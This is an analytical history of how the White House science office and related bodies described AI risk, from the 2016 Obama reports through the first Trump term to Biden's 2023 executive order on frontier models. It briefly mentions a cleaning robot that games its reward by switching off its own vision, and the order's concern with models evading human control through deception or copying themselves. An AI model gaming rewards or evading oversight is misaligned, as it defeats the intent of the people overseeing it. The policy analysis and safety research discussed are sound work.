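# How the White House science office has described AI risk, from Obama to Trump's second term

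## What OSTP does, and how its 2016 reports treated general AI

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the US president on science and technology. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the earlier arrangement for science advice. The president nominates its director, whom the Senate must confirm. The director advises on matters from health to national security, helps the budget office review federal research spending, and coordinates research programs across agencies. The office is small. Congress gave it $7.96 million for 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023).

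OSTP advises and coordinates but does not regulate. Its staff can recommend new rules for self-driving cars, for example, but only the Department of Transportation can write them. OSTP works alongside two other bodies. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), created in 1993, brings together the federal agencies that conduct or fund science, and OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of its committees. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), created in 1990, is a panel of outside experts co-chaired by OSTP's director. The White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page now lists AI first among the technologies in its description of the director's job.

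OSTP works mostly through other people's authority, so it matters who signed a document. OSTP can issue a request for public comment on its own. Many agencies have to agree on an NSTC report, even when OSTP staff lead the drafting, so a sentence in it about superintelligence may be milder or vaguer than what OSTP's director privately believed. The president issues executive orders, and agencies have to follow them.

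Each document's framing of AI risk shows in which harms come first, what its drafters say about general AI and catastrophe, and what they want government to do. General AI here means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Catastrophe means events such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or loss of human control over AI. Any of these parts of the framing can change without the others. A new administration may drop a word and keep the program behind it, or drop the program and keep the word.

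### Five workshops and 161 letters

In May 2016, President Obama's last year in office, the NSTC chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and OSTP's Ed Felten was a co-chair. Between May 24 and July 7, OSTP co-hosted five public workshops in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) also asked for written comments by July 22, and the White House (2016) released the 161 responses in September. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) followed in October, with a cover letter from John Holdren, OSTP's director, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer.

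The people who wrote in disagreed about general AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, included a sample of their views in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding what AI is. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios left to "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding for research on systems that learn what their users value, so that the field could start before serious problems occurred. Manuel Beltran of Boeing saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in general AI.

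Stephen Smith, writing for AI's main scientific society, the AAAI, took a position in between, close to the one the NSTC eventually took. Smith reported that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but said the field urgently needed a funded discipline of AI safety engineering because losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system.

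### "Very unlikely" within 20 years

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It described a "broad chasm" between general AI and narrow AI, which handles one kind of job, such as translating or playing Go. Holdren and Smith wrote in their letter that machines were very unlikely to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, or by 2036. In the body of the report, the NSTC's Committee on Technology endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

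Sixteen pages later, the report cites a survey that fits badly with this. Of the AI researchers who answered it, 80 percent expected human-level general AI eventually, and half put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 50 percent or more. Accepting both the letter and the survey means believing that the odds climb from very small in 2036 to about even four years later. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and one survey is not much to go on, but "consensus" still looks too strong. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's companion volume from the same month, says that there was no general consensus, but that most researchers thought general AI was decades away.

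The National Science and Technology Council had a reason to favor a late date for general AI, since the field has a long record of overconfident predictions. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI within the next 20 years. But the council also cited a study in which technology forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which undermines a confident "not before 2036" as much as a confident "soon". It had noted that the pace of progress since 2010 had surprised the experts. On one image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, when the human error rate was about 5 percent.

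Because predictions of when general AI would arrive were so uncertain, officials asked researchers at the workshops how government could tell that it was getting close. The researchers gave three kinds of answer. Some would watch for one system that can handle broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would watch for a single method that does work that used to require several. Still others would watch for progress on particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a model that has learned one task learns different ones much faster. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learns to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

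In late 2026, halfway through the 20 years, the forecast looks poor. Single models now translate, write poetry and software, and do research mathematics, so the milestones of unified methods and transfer learning have largely been reached. People can still argue over whether any system meets the council's full definition, but it is no longer reasonable to call general AI "very unlikely" before 2036.

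The council's practical response to general AI was to monitor progress toward it. It recommended that the subcommittee report milestones to senior officials, that government follow progress abroad, and that companies tell government when a milestone seemed near. It did not specify what should happen after a milestone was reached. According to slides from the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group, the subcommittee's charter ran from May 6, 2016 to July 31, 2017. An administration can renew such a charter, but fifteen months is a short term for a body assigned to monitor something decades away.

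### The "same policies" argument

The council did not hide the frightening scenario. It described how an AI might design a better AI, and so on, until machines raced far ahead of people, and it wrote that this could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". A footnote adds that such explosive growth is far from certain and may not be possible. What the National Science and Technology Council then offered was an argument for setting the scenario aside, which goes roughly as follows:

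1. Fears of superintelligent general AI are either justified or not.
2. In the near to medium term, the right federal policies are almost exactly the same in both cases.
3. Those policies are to attack the risks already visible, such as security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
4. So the fears should have little impact on current policy, though prudence calls for some attention to them.

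The argument is logically valid. If the same policies are best whether or not the fears are justified, nobody has to settle how likely the fears are to be justified. This would have appealed to a committee of twenty agencies, which could agree on privacy and research grants but would never have agreed on a probability of superintelligence.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which the council did little to support. The premise assumes, among other things, that government will have a long warning before general AI arrives. Some protections take years to build, such as staff who can test advanced systems, legal powers, and agreements with other countries. Government can leave these for later if general AI is forty years away, but if it is ten years away, some of them already belong in near-term policy, so the right policies are not the same in both cases. The argument therefore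 depends on the forecast, even though it seems to make the forecast unnecessary.

President Obama's reasoning was the same as OSTP's, but he openly stated the assumption that there would be a long warning before general AI arrived. Obama had guest-edited an issue of *Wired*, and the magazine published an interview with him on AI on October 12, MIT News reported. Holdren and Smith's letter has the same date. In the passages that MIRI quoted, Obama said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security. He saw some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would show general AI on the horizon. If it came into view over three decades, or five, "if ever", he said, then "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

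In 2016, most basic AI research came from universities and from commercial laboratories that published their findings. The council warned that if competition made the laboratories more secretive, government might find it harder to monitor progress toward general AI. It asked industry to keep government informed but did not propose requiring this.

Premise 2 also fails if some measure is worth its cost only when the larger risk is real. The council left room for exceptions with the word "almost", but did not discuss any. For example, a legal limit on how quickly companies may build more general systems would cost a great deal and bring little benefit if AI stays narrow. Someone might still want it if they put the odds of disaster at one in ten, but not at one in a million, so the decision again depends on the odds. The council reported that most people who commented on regulation thought broad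 rules for AI research inadvisable "at this time", but it did not ask whether such rules would still be inadvisable if the fears were justified.

Work on present risks may also not prepare researchers for larger ones. Andrew Critch of MIRI had written to OSTP that machine learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens. This is often the fastest way to learn about current systems, but Critch thought it was the wrong approach to a machine that might find clever ways around its constraints, and he wanted researchers to start developing a theory beforehand. The council's call for long-term research partly addresses this concern, if the research is funded.

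The argument holds up fairly well as advice given in 2016 for the next few years. Attention to present harms was worthwhile anyway, and early research cost little. But the argument includes no test for when it stops applying, which is a weakness.

### Sentencing, jobs and a cleaning robot

None of the report's 23 recommendations mentions general AI or superintelligence. Some address harms that the National Science and Technology Council ranked higher. One calls for a follow-up study of automation and jobs by the end of the year, and two call for evidence that AI systems used in "consequential decisions about individuals" are effective and fair.

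On jobs, the council relied on the White House's economists, who expected automation to hurt lower-wage workers most and perhaps widen the wage gap between more and less educated people. The proposed remedies were retraining and policies to share the gains broadly. This part of the report did not call for slowing AI development. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, had told the New York workshop that the biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it.

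On bias, speakers at the workshops repeatedly raised the risk scores that some judges used in sentencing and bail hearings. ProPublica reporters had found evidence that one commercial tool produced racially biased scores. The council also explained how bias can arise without ill will, using an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a model to spot false names. False names are often fanciful, so the model learns to treat a first name that occurs only once in the data as probably false. Even if the data represents the population perfectly, a small ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that occur only once, so the model will reject more of its real members.

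The council discussed safety after fairness, in a section headed "Safety and Control", and treated it as an engineering problem. A system that works in the laboratory will meet situations outside it that its designers did not anticipate. The council wrote that if developers cannot reach justified confidence that a system is safe and controllable, they should not deploy it. It took its examples from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which uses an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of failure. In one of these, reward hacking, the designers reward the robot when it sees no mess, and the robot learns to switch off its own vision.

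This is a household version of the superintelligence worry, since the robot does what it is rewarded for but defeats the purpose of the people who set the reward. The council did not make that connection and instead attributed the robot's failures to a lack of common sense, a problem on which researchers were making slow progress. It asked AI and safety professionals to build a mature field of AI safety engineering together, much as earlier engineers had done for aircraft and bridges, but it gave no agency the job of checking.

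The council also took a modest approach to regulation. It said that where existing rules already cover a risk, as with cars and drones, officials should first ask whether those rules are adequate, then adapt them if necessary, considering compliance costs and innovation. It said less about other kinds of large-scale harm than a later reader might expect. It treated AI in cybersecurity mainly as a help to defenders, called for a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons consistent with the laws of war, and did not mention engineered pathogens.

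### What the research plan added

A different group wrote the AI research plan, which later administrations updated in 2019 and 2023. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, led the task force, which included one OSTP official. The plan covered what federal research money should go to, at a time when the government spent about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research.

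General AI appears there first as a goal. Under Strategy 1, on long-term investment, the National Science and Technology Council described systems with the flexibility of human intelligence in learning, language, reasoning, creativity and planning, and said that building them would take long, sustained research. The government was therefore proposing to help create a technology it considered too remote to drive policy. Those positions are consistent if general AI is far off, but harder to reconcile if it is near.

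The safety passages are under Strategy 4. The drafters listed four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe: complex surroundings that nobody can test exhaustively, behavior that emerges as a system goes on learning after release, the variable ways in which people respond to a system, and "goal misspecification", where the goals in the program differ from the goals its author had in mind. Then, under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", they wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", which means that the software makes substantial changes to itself. They asked for research on four things:

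- monitoring built into a system, to check that its behavior still fits its designers' original goals;
- confinement, to stop a system from getting out while people are evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

The passage is only two sentences long, but it is the most specific statement in either 2016 document on loss of control. It also slightly qualifies the "same policies" argument, because research on values that survive self-modification addresses only the larger risk. Such values are of no use in a photo-captioning program, for example. The council presumably accepted the measure because research is cheap and restricts nobody.

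### Why MIRI was pleased and Hibbard was not

MIRI called the October report "very promising", praising OSTP for acknowledging the debate about AI risk and recommending research on longer-term capabilities. Its post quotes in full, without objection, the paragraph in which the council says that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. Many respondents had just dismissed the institute's subject as science fiction, so White House support for funding research on it was probably a good result for MIRI.

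In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at Edinburgh, liked the same paragraph for the opposite reason. He thought the report "wisely ignores" the idea of machines overtaking us, though it doesn't entirely ignore it. His complaints were about nearer-term issues. He said the council had put off the hard questions about jobs, even though AI might destroy work faster than society could adjust and cause a period of mass unemployment. He also said it had not addressed the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect. MIRI and Bundy could both approve of the paragraph because it offered research to MIRI's side and reassurance to Bundy's.

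Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, rejected the reassurance. Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, cited the council's statement that many people compare the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He wrote that AI should instead be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He predicted that machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. Because the rich could buy larger artificial brains and use them to get richer, he argued, a few very intelligent minds would end up making decisions that ordinary humans could not follow.

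Hibbard suspected that OSTP knew better and had played down AI to avoid alarming the public. His essay gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with a report that mentions human extinction. His objection is stronger on remedies. The council had asked for transparency when state and local governments use federal grants to buy AI for decisions about people. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. He also wanted a government effort to detect and analyze powerful AI, comparable to the one for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such an effort would not be justified for sentencing software or cleaning robots, only if AI's impact will be as large as Hibbard believed. On this view, the right policy in 2016 already depended on who was right about the future, which the council had denied.

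## The first Trump administration: American leadership and light regulation

OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director for the first two years of Donald Trump's presidency, until Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist, took the post in early 2019. Before then, the office's main voice on AI was Michael Kratsios, the deputy US chief technology officer. OSTP announced a White House summit on AI in May 2018, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Summit Gathering Academia, Business and Government* (2018).

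Kratsios's main concern was that regulators would slow AI down, Americans would adopt it late, and other countries would take the lead, though he did not deny that AI could do harm.

### "Imaginary beasts"

More than 100 officials, researchers and executives attended the White House summit on May 10, 2018. They discussed research, the workforce, barriers to innovation and uses of AI in particular industries. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) lists four main takeaways, none of which concerns safety. One is that burdensome regulations do not stop innovation but "just move it overseas".

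Kratsios made the same case in a speech that OSTP printed with the summary. He told the executives, "Our Administration is not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts", and said it would not accept international commitments "rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios". He said that most of AI's benefits and challenges were still unknown, but that this was "no excuse for preemptive government intervention". His one concrete example of harm from regulation was American rules on drones, which were already delivering medicines in Africa. Under those rules, he said, "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh".

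The drone example is fair, because delay can cost lives and regulators rarely get the blame for it. The speech's historical comparison is weaker. Kratsios pointed out that government had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off, but Congress did regulate it in 1926, once airplanes were in commercial use. AI was already in use by 2018. Some judges were using risk scores in sentencing, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence American People*, a fact sheet for the summit, noted that regulators had just approved an AI device for diagnosing eye disease.

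On jobs, Kratsios's position was close to the Obama White House's. He said that some displacement was "inevitable" and that government could not "sit idle" and hope the market would sort it out. The remedy was again retraining, this time with an emphasis on apprenticeships.

Kratsios also announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the government's most senior research officials. Its charter covers research priorities, federal data, computing and the workforce, and does not mention safety. The 2016 subcommittee on machine learning and AI continued under the new committee. In 2016 the NSTC wanted the subcommittee to report milestones on the way to general AI, but its 2019 list of the subcommittee's duties does not include this.

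### Executive Order 13859

On February 11, 2019, Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative. The text is in the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has five principles:

- drive technological breakthroughs;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to the "safe testing and deployment" of AI;
- train workers;
- foster public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values";
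- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

The order directed research agencies to treat AI as a priority but set no funding amount. It also directed agencies to open more federal data to AI researchers, and the president's national security adviser to organize a plan, which could be classified, for protecting the American advantage in AI. The order addressed safety mainly in its provisions on product testing, data release, and standards that make systems harder to attack.

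Under the fourth principle, the country needs trust and civil liberties "in order to fully realize the potential of AI technologies". In other words, people will not use what they distrust. This reasoning can justify real safety rules, since a run of accidents would put customers off. It works less well for harms that nobody notices. An applicant whom a biased hiring program rejects may never learn that a program was involved, so the bias does not reduce trust in the industry. The principle covers such cases only if it treats protecting civil liberties as a goal in its own right, and the order is ambiguous on that point.

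By September 2019 Kratsios was US chief technology officer. Kratsios (2019), in *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO*, called the initiative a "strategy to ensure American dominance in artificial intelligence". The main misuse of AI he described was by authoritarian governments abroad, which use it to watch their people and limit what they can say. Kratsios also reported nearly $1 billion in federal AI research outside defense, compared with about $1 billion in 2016 with defense included. The administration had also joined other democracies in signing AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Signing was compatible with the summit speech because the principles are not binding, but it meant the administration did not oppose all international agreement on AI.

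### How an agency was to weigh an AI rule

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 180 days to write guidance for regulators, in coordination with OSTP's director and two other White House officials. OMB invited public comment on a draft in January 2020 (*Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum*, 2020). Its director, Russell Vought, signed the final memo, M-21-06, on November 17, fifteen months after the deadline and two weeks after Trump lost the election. Kratsios had described the guidance as something "we're developing", so OSTP was clearly involved, but OMB held the authority. An OMB unit reviews significant new regulations before agencies issue them, so agencies had reason to take the memo seriously.

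Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, gave agencies ten principles, among them public participation, fairness, transparency, and safety and security. The advice on whether to regulate is scattered through the memo, but it amounts to roughly this procedure:

1. Identify the problem, and check whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private parties, already deal with it.
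2. Consider options short of regulation, such as guidance, voluntary standards, or pilot programs that waive existing rules.
3. Compare the risk with AI to the risk without it. If AI lowers the risk, regulations "presumably should permit that application".
4. Match the response to the danger. A low-risk product may need no rule, or only disclosure. For a high-risk one, consider whether it needs backup systems and how people would detect and repair its failures.
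5. If a rule still seems necessary, estimate its costs and benefits, and specify how well a product must perform instead of how its makers must build it.

Vought also told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". Under the precautionary principle, whoever introduces a technology has to show that it is safe, and government limits its use until then. *Ten Ways Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the technology think tank ITIF a week before Trump's order, argues that for most innovations the principle does more harm than good because it leads people to dwell on hypothetical worst cases. ITIF made an exception for technologies such as nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. So even on ITIF's view, the case against precaution for AI depends on AI not being that kind of technology.

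Vought's warning rules out very little if taken literally, because nobody defends an *impossibly* high standard. But an official deciding whether to propose a rule would more likely take it as general discouragement, especially since Vought also wrote in the memo that not regulating may be the right choice.

The device for eye disease shows how the comparison in step 3 works. It detects diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a town have diabetes and 100 of them have the disease. Half of those 100 never see an eye specialist, so doctors find only 50 cases. Software in ordinary clinics could check all 1,000 people. It would find 85 of the 100 cases and wrongly refer 90 people without the disease to a specialist. The agency should compare 35 more people treated in time with 90 unnecessary appointments. A rule that kept the software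 off the market until it found 99 cases in 100 is the sort of precaution Vought had in mind, and it would leave those 35 people undiagnosed. A better rule might require the maker to publish error rates and retest the software after each update.

If specialists in another town already find 95 of the 100 cases, clinics that replace them with the same software will miss ten more. Whether the software helps depends on what it replaces, so an agency that approves it on the first town's figures could do harm in the second. Averages can also hide differences in the kind of mistake made, and Vought told agencies to ask whether AI changes the *type* of error. This matters a great deal for driving, because human drivers make their mistakes separately, while a faulty update could cause the same mistake in every car of a fleet on the same day.

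The method still makes sense for products like these, where someone can count the errors on both sides. It helps much less with a danger that has never occurred, because there is no record to compare. Where no comparison was available, Vought told agencies to also evaluate the risks and costs of *not* using the system. That is reasonable for a medical device, but the memo has no matching advice on how to estimate a rare and very large loss.

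### Did the new tone reach the research plan?

In June 2019 the NSTC issued an update of the 2016 AI research plan, with a cover letter from Kratsios. The update kept the original text of the seven strategies and put new material above it in shaded boxes, so the two versions are easy to compare.

After three years of progress, the National Science and Technology Council reprinted the 2016 passage on general AI with its forecast of "decades away" unchanged. In the new box, it called general-purpose AI a "long-term goal" and asked for sustained work to "fully realize the vision". If anything, the government was a little keener on building general AI than before.

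The council also kept the safety chapter, including the warning about goal misspecification and the whole passage on recursive self-improvement. That passage still included its requests for research, so the administration, which had mocked "imaginary beasts" in 2018, was officially asking for research on software that rewrites itself.

Reprinting the earlier text is weak evidence of conviction. The council had asked the public what to change, and none of the nearly 50 responses called for removing a strategy, so keeping the text was the easy choice. The new material is better evidence that the council took safety seriously. The 2019 update says that researchers now understood better how AI systems can "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", but that technical solutions "remain elusive". It calls for methods that make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and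 containment of AI" safe and that keep up with AI's growing capability. The word "containment" suggests a concern about losing control of AI.

The projects listed beside this text are more ordinary. The intelligence agencies' research arm had started two programs, SAILS and TrojAI, and its military counterpart, DARPA, had started GARD. The council described all three as defenses against attacks on AI systems. The chapter also lists safety guidance for automated vehicles and a Pentagon commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety", but no program on value learning or self-modification. The long-term passage stayed in the plan, but nothing in the chapter shows that agencies had acted on it.

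The National Science and Technology Council made most of its cuts at the front of the 2019 document, where busy readers look. In its 2016 summary, the council had written that "assurance is needed" of safe and controlled operation before AI systems are in widespread use. In the 2019 summary, it asked only for better knowledge of how to design safe systems, although the demand for assurance remains in the safety chapter. The council also removed a sentence about risks to jobs and uncertain safety from the introduction, while the new cover letter and introduction describe Trump's emphasis on American leadership. Leadership was already an aim in 2016, when the council wrote in its summary that research should help the country "remain a world leader in AI".

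The council also left out at least one suggestion it received. The AAAI, the AI researchers' society, sent comments that appear in *AI RFI Responses* (2018), a collection from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. The society was still skeptical about superintelligence, but it worried about systems that make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, such as those used in high-speed financial trading. It wanted government to consider limits on speed and scale in some settings. The safety chapter does not include this proposal. The council said that the plan covered research and did not recommend regulation, so the proposal belonged in OMB's guidance, if anywhere, but Vought did not include it there either.

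On the whole, the change of tone altered how the council introduced the research agenda much more than the agenda itself.

### Where catastrophe went

In 2016 the NSTC described human extinction as a possible outcome but argued that it should have little effect on current policy. Neither the scenario nor the argument appears in the main documents of Trump's first term. The executive order does not mention general AI or catastrophe. The word "catastrophic" appears in the 2019 safety chapter only in a footnote, in the title of a paper on risks from general AI. Kratsios came closest to addressing the subject in his remark about worst-case scenarios, when he dismissed such fears without giving a reason.

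Vought's memo covers only "narrow" AI, which performs specialized tasks. It excludes general AI, even though the legal definition of AI that it cites is broad enough to include systems "designed to think or act like a human". This boundary was already becoming hard to apply. Five months earlier, OpenAI had opened access to GPT-3, which was far from general AI but not well described as "specialized", since the one language model could translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

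A version of the control problem does appear in an appendix. Vought wrote that when people delegate decisions to AI, its pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". He then listed harms to privacy, civil rights, security and safety. Vought thought that existing approaches to risk remained relevant, because delegating to people carries some of the same dangers, but acknowledged that AI might make new demands on them. The appendix tells agencies to consider "capability control methods" for high-risk uses among the applications they already oversee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used that term for ways of restricting a superintelligence.

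The documents give more attention to misuse. Vought asked agencies to watch for cyberattacks, malicious uses of AI and threats to national security, but did not discuss how large such harms might become or mention engineered pathogens.

### The charge of neglect

Complaints began with the summit. Quartz's *The US plan for AI* noted that Kratsios had offered little formal framework led by government. Bloomberg's *White House Tells Google, Goldman It Won't Rush to Regulate AI* (2018) reported increasing calls for regulation from lawmakers and consumer groups, and worry about biased data. Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University, agreed that the country did not need a centralized approach, but he said in Fox Business' *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* that officials should discuss the effects on consumers and on workers whose jobs were becoming obsolete.

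The most detailed criticism came after Vought's memo. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* accepts much of the approach, including its focus on particular sectors and its stronger protections for riskier uses, and finds the ten principles consistent with what leading experts on AI ethics recommend. But it objects to how agencies were supposed to use the principles. Agencies had to work through them before making a new rule, so fairness and safety became checklist items for regulators to complete instead of reasons to act. Meanwhile, companies could use AI to discriminate on a large scale, watch people, and make decisions that are hard to understand or challenge in court.

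Kratsios argued that the country could keep its values without new restrictions. In remarks that MeriTalk reported, he rejected the "false dichotomy" between the benefits of technology and "our moral compass", and defended a "light-touch" approach. Vought argued that many uses of AI raise no new issues and that existing law already applies to them. A lender that discriminates, for example, breaks the law whether or not it uses software. Vought added that the agencies that know each industry can fill any gaps.

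This is a good reply to calls for a single AI law, but Brookings wanted existing agencies to update their own rules, and named several that needed to. The Food and Drug Administration had to work out how to keep medical devices safe when makers update them with new data. Labor and employment officials had to examine hiring software. The housing department had just finished a discrimination rule that, according to Brookings, made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them. Existing agencies have to do this work if they are the safeguard, and a memo that keeps stressing the costs of regulation makes them less likely to do it.

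The memo's effect is hard to judge, because Vought gave agencies until May 17, 2021 to submit their plans, four months into the next presidency. After leaving government, Kratsios told the House science committee that implementation of Trump's two AI orders, the second issued in 2020, "has fallen short". He cited a Stanford study that found agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements in the two orders and a related law. The argument that existing agencies were enough had depended on them carrying out the president's orders. Kratsios still favored sector-specific rules based on risk and good testing.

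## The Biden administration: from civil rights to frontier models

Under President Biden, OSTP first focused on the harms that Brookings had accused the Trump administration of playing down. In October 2021 it proposed a bill of rights for a world full of AI. EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) quotes OSTP as writing that the country should "clarify the rights and freedoms" it expects such technologies to respect. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and OSTP's deputy director for science and society, led the work, and a year of public consultation followed.

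Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced the result in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on October 4, 2022. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, was OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, and Ami Fields-Meyer was chief of staff in Nelson's division. Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's research agency, had become OSTP's director the day before. ChatGPT came out eight weeks later, and by the end of 2023 the administration was also asking whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

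### A hiring program and the five protections

OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It has five principles:

- systems should be safe and effective;
- algorithms should not discriminate;
- people should have control over data about them;
- people should know when a system is in use and why it reached its decision;
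- people should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix mistakes.

One of OSTP's examples was a hiring tool trained on the records of a company with mostly male employees. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Deleting each applicant's sex from the data would not have fixed this, because the word was a proxy for sex. OSTP therefore asked developers to look for such proxies as well as use representative data.

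Suppose 200 men and 200 equally qualified women apply for a job, and a hiring tool shortlists 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rate for women is 15 percent, half the 30 percent rate for men. Federal employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign. An employer following the Blueprint would compare these rates before using the tool and regularly afterward. The employer would also tell applicants that software had ranked them and let them ask for a person to review the result. This notice addresses hidden bias, which Trump's 2019 order, with its emphasis on public trust, might not have covered.

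The Blueprint did not bind the employer. It "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", according to a disclaimer quoted in the CHRO Association's *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022). The association, which represents heads of human resources, called the document a step back from the White House's original proposal. Discrimination law still applied to the hiring tool, as Vought had pointed out in 2020, but the Blueprint added no penalty or right to sue.

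OSTP did not discuss general AI or catastrophe in the Blueprint, but the document's first principle could still apply to a dangerous general model. Under that principle, as reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), developers should test systems before deployment, consider unsafe outcomes beyond the intended use, and accept that the right decision may be not to deploy a system at all. However, OSTP's examples were things like hospital software that gave false alarms about sepsis, and they would not have shown a developer how to test a chatbot for knowledge of pathogens.

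### From ChatGPT to Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company at the White House. On July 21, those four companies plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection made voluntary commitments. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models for biological and chemical risks, hacking ability, the capacity to copy themselves, and bias. They also promised to protect their models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the White House could not enforce them.

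Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before national security. But the first set of instructions to agencies concerns safety and security, and civil rights come several sections later. The order does not use the term "general AI". Its central term is "dual-use foundation model", which means a model that:

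- developers trained on broad data, generally without hand-labeled examples;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- works in a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

Biden gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The control problem, which in the first Trump term had come up mainly in a reprinted research agenda and an appendix, was now part of a legal definition.

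Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. Outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, were around a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

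The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report. It set the threshold at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computing used to train a model, while the definition concerns what the model can do. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing, so the threshold could miss a dangerous model and include a harmless one. For this reason, Biden allowed the Commerce Department to revise it.

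Commerce received most of the new authority over frontier models. It was to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to collect reports on companies' training plans, security, and safety test results. Its standards agency, NIST, was to write guidance on testing. On November 1 Harris announced that Commerce would also set up an AI Safety Institute, which the second Trump administration renamed. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. OSTP's main regulatory task was to write rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. It was also to work with the budget office on where government most needed AI staff, and to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

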